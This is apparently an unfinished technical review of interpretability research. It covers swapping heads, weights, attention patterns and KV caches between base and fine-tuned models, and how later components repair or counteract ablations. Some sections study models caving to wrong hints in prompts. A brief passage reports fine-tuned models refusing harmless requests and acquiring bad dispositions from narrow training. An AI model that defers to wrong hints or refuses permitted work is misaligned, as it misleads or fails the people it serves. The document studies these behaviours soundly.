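Swapping parts between a base model and its fine-tuned version tests whether the heads that differ between them cause the difference in behaviour. A circuit comparison can identify those heads but can't show whether they are the cause. If fine-tuning built a mechanism into certain heads, copying them from the tuned model into the base model should transfer the behaviour, and putting the base model's versions into the tuned model should remove it.

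Researchers can copy a head's output, weights or attention pattern from one model to another. Copying the output, as Zhu and colleagues did with head 19 of layer 18, is called cross-model activation patching. The copied output reflects everything the donor model computed up to that head. Copying the weights moves only the head itself, which then processes the receiving model's inputs. Copying the attention pattern changes which positions the head reads from, but not what it copies from them. These swaps can give different results because a head's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights.

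A swap that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the head may be irrelevant or the procedure may be too weak to change anything. It therefore helps to have a positive control, meaning a swap that uses the same procedure and does change the behaviour.

### Entity tracking

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. In their task, the model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in Box F") and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used a low-rank adapter, while FLoat's updated all the weights. Goat and FLoat both did better than Llama-7B at the task, although the arithmetic data contained no boxes.

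The researchers first traced the circuit in Llama-7B by patching one path between heads at a time, then pruned it to 72 heads. Some of these heads find the correct object's position in the list and pass it to the last token. Others, the value fetchers, use that position to attend to the object and copy it. To check that the signal is a position, the researchers replaced the outputs of the position-finding heads with their outputs from a run on a different text. The model then named the object in its own list at the position the correct object had held in the other text.

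Next they ran the same 72 heads inside each tuned model, with every other head mean-ablated. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 14.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna | 67 | 65 |
| Goat | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero, so the old circuit survives. But it accounts for only 7 of the 16 points Goat gained over the base model. When the researchers traced the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

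Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same text. Copying the heads that carry the object's position to the last token raised accuracy substantially, and copying the value fetchers raised it to the tuned models' level. The base model could use the imported outputs, which is good evidence that the base and tuned models still encode information in compatible ways. The results are weaker evidence about where the improvement came from, because the value fetchers write almost directly to the prediction. Copying their output is close to copying the answer, whatever made that answer better. The copied heads also came from the larger, 175-head circuits, so the test mixes improved old heads with added ones. The researchers suspect that both contributed.

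### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied the question in small models whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, a transformer learned to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. Its training data included many examples of counting a's and, in one version, almost none of counting b's. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. A model could get those strings right by counting the a's and adding one.

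The model trained on few b's learned that shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern did not hold. At the lower fine-tuning learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. A linear classifier could still recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate activations. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper because the old ability still runs underneath it.

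Further training removes a wrapper quickly. In a more realistic test, the researchers took models that wrote short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, a model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had never trained on twists. When both were then trained to write twists, the first model reached 56% after 30 steps and the second 31%. After 300 steps they were at 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the second model had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each was probably measured on few stories, but the first model had the same head start in training loss.

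The result depends on the learning rate and the data. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, and in many runs they built the data so that the model could use its old ability as a shortcut. They also tested a transformer with a counting program written directly into its weights, where the attention pattern shows which letter the model counts. After fine-tuning to count b's, its attention stayed on the a's in most runs. It moved only when the data contained no shortcut, so that the old mechanism was of no use, and the learning rate was the higher of the two.

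### The heads behind wrong hints

Gupta and colleagues ran a fuller set of swaps on the heads that pull a model towards a wrong answer when the prompt hints at it. They call it caving when a model switches from the right answer to the hinted one. Their hints took four forms: a user's guess, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong label.

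To find the heads, they worked within one model at a time. They reset each head's output at the last token to the value it had on the same question without the hint, then ranked the heads by how many switches this reversed. Resetting the top eight together reversed 92% of held-out switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the held-out switches had also been used to select the heads. When the researchers left one type of hint out of the selection, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by that type of hint. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%.

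The researchers sort the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, and writers, which usually attend elsewhere but reverse many switches when reset. The evidence that readers pass the hint to writers is weak. In the one model where the researchers tested this path, resetting three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers were held fixed. Resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers pass on signals from other heads too. Readers may also attend to a letter just because the model is about to choose it.

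Comparing the models' behaviour in chat format suggests that these heads did not exist before alignment training. On questions that both models answered correctly without a hint, the Llama-3.1-8B base model never caved, while Meta's instruction-tuned version caved on 48%. But this comparison covers only 40 questions, because the base model rarely answers correctly in chat format. In plain text, with 173 questions, the base model caved on 75% and the tuned one on 58%.

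Gupta and colleagues took Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning and replaced the query and output matrices of three reader heads, three writer heads or all six with those of its base model. If fine-tuning had written cue-following into these matrices, caving should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 80% to between 81% and 82%. In Gemma-2-2b, tested on questions chosen because the tuned model caved on them, caving fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

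In the positive control, copying weights in the other direction, from the tuned model into the base, did change behaviour when the weights came from early layers. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised the base model's caving rate from 21% to 57%, and copying the first twelve layers in full raised it to 90%. All six reader and writer heads are in layer 15 or later, so much of what fine-tuning changed lies upstream of them.

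Copying the tuned heads into the base model can test whether they are enough to produce caving, but the result here is weak because the base models had few correct answers to abandon. In chat format without a hint, the Llama base model answered 3% of questions correctly and the Gemma base model 17%. The researchers also set no numerical threshold for the weight swaps in advance. They conclude only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified, and leave open the possibility that it changed these heads in other ways.

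If the heads already exist, a little training should be enough to bring them into use. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 optimisation steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, this model gave the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on all 939,000 examples in Tulu's mixture. Even training on 200 code examples produced 81% to 91%. Resetting the eight heads found earlier in Meta's instruction-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on assistant examples, while resetting random heads undid at most 3%.

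Fifty steps on unrelated data are unlikely to build a mechanism for following hints, but they could easily teach a model to treat the chat format as a question to answer, which would let an existing mechanism operate there. In another experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers measured the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations at layer 12, on prompts without hints, and added it to the base model. Caving rose from 18% to 87%, while adding a random vector of similar size left it at 18%. The steered model reproduced the tuned model's caving but not its accuracy, answering only 40% of unhinted questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model.

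### Swapping attention patterns across the reinforcement learning stage

Like Tulu 3, OLMo 2 is an openly documented model family whose training ends with reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after that stage. They measured susceptibility, or how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. It rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, where the relative change in weights from reinforcement learning was 45 times smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model.

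To locate the change, they ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded every attention pattern in the six layers just below the readers. Then they ran one checkpoint again with the other's patterns in those layers. Everything else, including the values that the heads copy, came from the checkpoint's own weights. They scored the result as

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}},$$

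where $S$ is susceptibility. If one checkpoint scores 0.20, the donor scores 0.28, and the swap takes the first to 0.25, then $M$ is 0.05 / 0.08, or about 0.63.

For hints of the "I think the answer is B" kind, $M$ in the two directions of the swap was 0.72 and 0.73 for the 8B Tulu model, and 0.61 and 0.62 for the 7B OLMo model. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct. But the effect being divided up is modest, since reinforcement learning had raised susceptibility to a graded set of such hints by about 7 percentage points in each model.

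Swapping patterns in any six layers might have disturbed the model enough to shift its answers, so the researchers decided in advance that the chosen layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. Tulu failed this test. Two of the random control sets happened to include layer 17, which holds the main writer head, and moved 63% and 74% of the difference. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per model that avoided the circuit's layers, and none moved more than 30% in either direction. Swapping layer 17 alone moved about two-thirds, and swapping it along with the six middle layers moved almost 90%. This explanation is coherent, but the researchers noticed layer 17's role on the same questions they used to test it.

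They list thirteen preset criteria their experiments did not meet. For instance, scaling only the reader heads' attention to the hint up or down moved 36% to 37% of the difference in OLMo and none of it in Tulu, where they had expected most of it to move. They kept the criteria in their own log, without external timestamps. The circuit also matters less outside multiple choice. When models answered in free text, resetting the heads reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, where resetting random heads reversed up to 5%.

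In Tulu, then, the change from reinforcement learning acts through attention in the layers below the reader heads and in the writer's layer, not in the reader heads themselves. The swap shows where the change takes effect, but some of the altered weights could be in earlier layers, because a layer's attention patterns depend on the residual stream it receives as well as on its own weights.

### A moved head still reads its host's inputs

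In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared copying a component's output with copying its weights, using base and instruction-tuned Llama models of three sizes. The task was to follow instructions such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. For each component, they measured how far a copy moved the base model's activations towards the state associated with following the instruction.

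Copying outputs pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to individual MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads in the tuned model ruined its performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. When the researchers traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads, on average about 35% of those neurons were ones that weight copying had found. The important heads also attended to the instruction far more in the tuned model than in the base model.

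A head like this would correctly be described as emergent in a circuit comparison, because it has begun to attend to something and the behaviour depends on it. It would also correctly be described as old in a weight swap, because its own matrices contribute little to the change. Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output matrices, as Gupta and colleagues did in their main test, because heads in many of these models share key and value matrices with their neighbours. This version of the swap would not detect a change in the shared matrices.

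Swapping activations can also fail because the swap copies the wrong part of them, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the gain from fine-tuning does not transfer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a base model that scored 36.3% on its task before fine-tuning. Copying the tuned model's activations in a set of "Fourier planes", two-dimensional slices of the activation space, raised the score only to 37.3%. Copying them along the main directions in which the two models' activations differed at layer 18 raised it as high as 73.0%, and 16 such directions were enough to recover 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance. The base model's later layers could evidently use the improved activations without further training.

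### Directions that training reuses

Besides copying parts between models, one can test whether a mechanism existed before fine-tuning by finding a direction in the base model's activations and checking whether it controls the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a model's readiness to follow a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways, then reran a search for the eight heads whose removal most affected this behaviour. In the versions they searched, trained with GRPO, SFT or DPO, seven or eight of the starting model's top eight heads were still in the top eight. A matched task, recalling facts from memory, shared none of these heads.

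They also computed the average difference in activations between cases where the starting model followed the passage and cases where it followed its memory. Adding this direction to the starting model reproduced 35% of the gain from DPO, at a strength that passed their checks for side effects. Subtracting it from the DPO model cut the rate of following the passage from 70% to 43%, compared with subtracting a random direction. The researchers interpret this as suppressing the gain, but in the SFT model subtraction cut the rate to 27%, well below the starting model's roughly 46%, so it also removed ability that was there before training. The direction controls this behaviour whether or not a model has had extra training. The 35% from adding it is better evidence of reuse, though it leaves most of the gain unexplained.

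"Pre-existing" here means present in an instruction-tuned model. The heads might have acquired this role during the earlier instruction tuning, and Gupta and Gupta make no claim about the raw pretrained model.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did start from a pretrained base. They studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran the base Llama-3.1-8B model on text written by DeepSeek's distilled reasoning version of it. They then averaged the base model's layer 10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average over the whole text.

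Adding the resulting direction, computed from the base model, to the reasoning model during generation made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model itself worked about as well, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean that they point the same way). Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength. Directions built the same way from other kinds of reasoning step had much less effect on the reasoning model. The base-derived direction does not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that tends to precede a change of mind.

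So the base model already represented something relevant, but only the reasoning model responded to it by backtracking. This is evidence for both sides, because fine-tuning reused a representation and created, or at least greatly strengthened, the step that turns it into a behaviour. Ward and colleagues tested only one model and did not identify the heads or neurons that perform this step. The direction was active through much of the text, including many places with no backtracking, so it is at most one part of the trigger. Random noise also produced some extra backtracking, which suggests that the reasoning model starts backtracking easily.

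### Skills that the base model lacks

Most of the evidence for reuse comes from tasks that the starting model could partly do, which Wang and colleagues saw as a weakness of earlier fine-tuning studies. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B tracked entities 66% of the time, base models followed hints in plain text, and the Qwen model followed the contradicting passage in about half of cases.

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) studied twelve fine-tuned behaviours, including skills that the base models struggled with, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. As a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. In a standard transformer, earlier text can influence later tokens only through this cache. Loos and Eberle swapped the caches of the base and fine-tuned models, so that each generated its answer while reading the keys and values that the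 other had computed.

A base model that read the tuned model's cache for the prompt took on habits such as answering in German, refusing harmless requests or showing its working when told not to. Tuned models mostly lost these habits when they read the base model's cache. Bad dispositions acquired from narrow training data, such as a file of bad medical advice, also transferred in part. Skills mostly did not transfer. With the tuned model's cache, the base models could not extract records as structured data or translate requests into a formal notation, and they only partly managed to convert Georgian and Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

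This split matches what each base model could already do. Loos and Eberle note that an ordinary prompt can also produce all the habits, so the cache was activating behaviour the base model already had. The skills needed the tuned weights during generation, as expected if fine-tuning had built something new. But the experiment doesn't show whether anything new is in the attention heads or the MLPs, or whether existing heads were producing the skills from better inputs. It also doesn't establish a limit on what a cache can carry, since others have trained caches directly and matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

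The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects the result. At the standard rate, a Qwen model tuned to answer in German stopped doing so when it used the base model's cache. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers stayed in German, and at twenty times, 86% did. At higher rates, the model learned the habit in the generation step as well as in the processing of the prompt. Jain and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their counting models. Studies that use gentle fine-tuning may therefore find more reuse than they would with stronger training.

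Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that circuits are much less stable than the reuse account implies. They tracked circuits through supervised fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found large shifts, mostly in attention and much less in MLPs. The shifts were larger on tasks the model had not mastered, but even on a task it already got more than 85% right, other components replaced many of the important ones. Locating a circuit and then training only its components can therefore block learning, because the mechanism can't move to the frozen components it would otherwise have used.

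Their main measure adds up the absolute change in every connection's effect, so the distance would be large if every connection doubled its effect, even though no component had been replaced. Chen and colleagues show that circuits for an unmastered task also vary with the sample of examples used to find them, which could explain some of the apparent movement on those tasks. The measured movement is compatible with Gupta and Gupta's stable top eight heads, since a few dominant heads can keep their places while hundreds of weaker connections change. Wang and colleagues' arithmetic models, which began with low accuracy, also had fairly stable heads and changing connections.

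A more direct test would be to swap weights for a skill that the base model fails at under any prompt. If copying the tuned heads alone produced the skill, fine-tuning would have built it into them. If the heads had no effect until the tuned early layers were copied too, the heads would have changed function because of their inputs. If the tuned early layers were enough with the base model's own heads, those heads could already perform their role before fine-tuning and lacked only the right input.

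## What other components do when one is ablated

Disabling a supposedly new head to measure how much worse the model gets also changes the output of every later component, because each one receives a residual stream without the head's output. These changes often make up for part of the loss, so the model may get only slightly worse even when the head is important.

### Direct effect, total effect and repair

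A head can raise the logit of the correct next token in two ways. Its output can go directly through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix, or later components can take that output as input and affect the logit themselves. The head's direct effect is its contribution through the first route only. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the head and lets the outputs of later components change as a result.

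Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and nothing else changes, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

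| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What the later components did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | made no net difference |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | made up part of the loss |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | more than made up the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | worked worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | offset part of the gain from removing a harmful head |

Rushing and Nanda call the case in the fourth row downstream breakage. It has the same score as the last row, −0.3, although the two cases are quite different, so the score can only be interpreted alongside the sign of the direct effect. The score is also a net figure, so a head whose removal sets off 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of breakage would score zero.

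The measure suits heads that write the answer directly. A previous-token head supplies information to an induction head, so it may have almost no direct effect, and nearly all the damage from removing it would count as breakage. This matters for emergent heads, many of which are in the early and middle layers.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the names task on which Chhabra and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-2 small. It is usually called indirect object identification because the answer is the person who receives something, such as Rebecca in the earlier example, where Mark occurs twice. The 2023 study that first mapped the circuit assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 heads: nine that detect the repeated name, four inhibition heads, three name movers, two negative name movers and eight backup name movers.

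The researchers found the backups by disabling the three name movers together and looking for heads whose contribution grew. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit margin of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the repair.

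These heads contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not idle, and "backup" may be the wrong word for them. Rushing and Nanda point out that the same heads move names in ordinary text. When the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads also moved names in this task. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model builds up its prediction gradually, with each layer improving on a running guess. On this view, several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it if earlier ones haven't. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis, but they also offer evidence against it, including an anecdotal observation that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired.

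### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, which disables random units at each training step. The 2023 study suggested that dropout had caused the model to develop backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that components also compensate for an ablated one in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

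*The Hydra Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole layer of attention heads or one MLP at a time, replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to that logit. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

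McGrath and colleagues use simple algebra to show why ablation alone can't separate these two responses. Let an early component output $x$, which normally equals $u$, and let a later component add $f$, so the result is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the early one, and $y$ is zero with or without $x$. If instead $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ when $x$ is set to zero, the later component is a backup, and $y$ is $u$ in both cases. Ablating $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged under either response, even though the cancelling component was already acting before the ablation and the backup was not.

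### Components that work against the answer

The cancelling kind turned out to be common. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small (L10H7), one of the negative name movers. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this suppression, they kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

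In the names task, the name movers predict Rebecca, so L10H7 attends to Rebecca and weakens that prediction. When the name movers are ablated, L10H7 has much less to suppress, so the right answer recovers somewhat without any head taking over their work. McDougall and colleagues added up how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads responded by a different mechanism.

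Copy suppression also gives a simpler explanation for the changes Chhabra and colleagues saw in the negative name movers, which grew stronger with fine-tuning and switched to suppressing Mark when the training answer was always Mark. Neither change requires new weights in these heads, because a head that suppresses whatever earlier heads predict will do so more strongly when the prediction is stronger, and will suppress a different name when the prediction changes. A comparison of circuits before and after fine-tuning would still show a change in the negative heads.

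Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Zeroing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and the self-repair is 0.7. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons do much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons helped most varied with the text. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

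### Repair by rescaling

Some repair involves no component at all. Before the last matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, because the head's output usually points in a similar direction to what the other components have written. The factor then drops to $S'$, and everything left in the stream gets larger. If no component reacts, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change is

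$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and ablating the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

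For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide because fractions of small direct effects can take extreme values. Zeroing one last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping.

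Rushing and Nanda ran these tests on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. Averages don't show how much repair varied between tokens. For a single head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the original direct effect on another. Some heads had large direct effects with no clear relation to the effect of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and warned that some of it may result from giving a model internal activations that no input could produce.

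### Searching for hidden backups

A head that is completely inactive until another head is ablated looks just like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this for any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. They therefore measure each head twice. First they ablate it in the intact model and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. Then they remove a known set of important heads, ablate the candidate again, and score it by how much its effect increases.

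On the names task, with the three name movers as the known set, a true backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard score, computed on the intact model, reached 67%. As a control, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth, in the damage they did and in how far they moved the output. Removing those sets instead lowered the figure to about 40%, which is no better than chance. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of that size. Holding the normalisation factor fixed raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups stand out.

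The method is less convincing outside this circuit. On twelve test cases covering four kinds of head, its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads picked by the method improved a circuit for repeated text more than random heads did when added to it. In five of the eight, they also improved it more than the model's next-strongest induction heads did.

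*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a head's measured effect depends on the direction of the patch. The corrupted sentences contain no repeated name. For L9H9, the strongest name mover in the circuit, patching the corrupted output into the normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while patching the normal output into the corrupted run raised it by 2.58. L9H9 ranks twelfth by the first measure. Ablating more heads also doesn't always do more damage. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing the 26 circuit heads alone. With the circuit ablated, the remaining heads push towards the wrong name.

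They also found that the backup heads respond differently when the name movers are ablated. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harmful to helpful, but L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 mattered about as much as before. In Chhabra and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning turned L10H10 from a backup into a main name mover.

### Ablation as a dose

The work described so far compares an intact model with an ablated one. This comparison can show that a later component changed, but not whether it switched on or had been opposing the ablated head all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) vary the strength of the intervention to find out which.

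Ahmad and colleagues' main task is to classify statements as true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. They tested four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). For each model, they kept the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the evidence for the correct answer.

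Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on the statement in the prompt and $a'$ on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$ the difference. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it sits halfway and carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner.

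Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose which. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and setting the neuron to zero while the model reads the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is further from normal than swapping in the partner's value. If the two activations are 4.5 and 3.5, the same ablation gives a dose of −8. Mean ablation usually gives a dose nearer 0, but in these models it reached doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs. Resampling from other statements has roughly even odds of leaving the signal almost unchanged, if the donor is of the same kind, or reversing it, if the donor is of the opposite kind. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that these uncontrolled doses account for some of the noise in earlier studies, which seems plausible, though they tested this only where prompts come in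 matched pairs.

### The straight-line law

Next they measured what later components do at each dose. They work with directions, by which they mean the fixed vectors that a single neuron, or one channel of an attention head, adds to the residual stream. To measure a direction $r$, they set the core to dose $\lambda$, replace $r$'s activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, and record how far the margin for the right verdict falls. That fall is $r$'s contribution, $E_r(\lambda)$. A positive value means that the direction supports the right verdict and a negative one that it works against it. Between doses of −1 and 1 they found

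$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues fit it separately for true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the core's signal reaches the verdict through $r$. They call $r$ a relay if the slope is positive, meaning $r$ passes the signal on, and a counterweight if it is negative, meaning $r$ opposes the signal.

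One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has $\text{own}_r$ of about −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ of about −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.39 + 0.40 = 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 with the core at its midpoint. Ablating the core therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which a researcher might report as compensation, although the neuron's response to the core has not changed.

The shape of the curve distinguishes a counterweight from a backup. A backup that switches on would stay at its resting value as the core's signal weakened and rise only once the signal fell below some level, so its curve would be flat near $\lambda = 1$. A straight line with a non-zero slope means that even a slight weakening of the core changes the direction's contribution, so the link is already active in the intact model.

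The researchers used the weights alone to pick 97 directions whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". The core could influence 81 of these, and 68 of the 81 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A direction counted as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero. This is a weaker condition than lying on a line, and a few of the 68 fit a line poorly.

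For a better test of shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model (out-of-sample $R^2$). That makes a sharp switch unlikely for the directions with the strongest links, which dominate the score. It doesn't show that the relationship is exactly straight, since the new doses lie between the old ones. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new doses with about a sixth of the squared error, so there is some curvature, though it is small.

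Researchers can predict the size of the slope without running the model. For each direction, they computed how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the weights the direction uses to read the residual stream. Across the four models, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of $\gamma_r$ was between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict the slope's sign, so finding out whether a component is a counterweight or a relay still requires an intervention. The alignment also correlates about equally well with a direction's contribution in the intact model, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two relationships.

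### The same test in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the task and the directions themselves, so they repeated the experiment on the names task, using the published circuit. They varied the signal in two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured the ten circuit heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the seven, the copy-suppressing head L10H7, had a slope seven times larger than any other head's. Of the three that didn't follow the law, two barely responded. The third, L11H10, responded along a curve, which became almost straight when the researchers controlled L10H7 together with the core.

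Their slopes can be compared with the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who ablated each head with and without the three name movers. A positive change in those results means the head helped more, or harmed less, without the name movers.

| Head | Change in the head's effect once the name movers are gone | Slope $\gamma_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 (backup) | +0.60 | −0.127 |
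| L10H2 (backup) | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 (backup) | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| L11H9 (backup) | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 (backup) | at most 0.02 either way | −0.018 |
| L10H1 (backup) | at most 0.02 either way | −0.004 (not significant) |

The two groups used different interventions and the units aren't comparable, but the order is nearly the same. The heads that seem to compensate after an ablation are the ones with the steepest slopes in the model's normal operating range.

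### How far the law reaches

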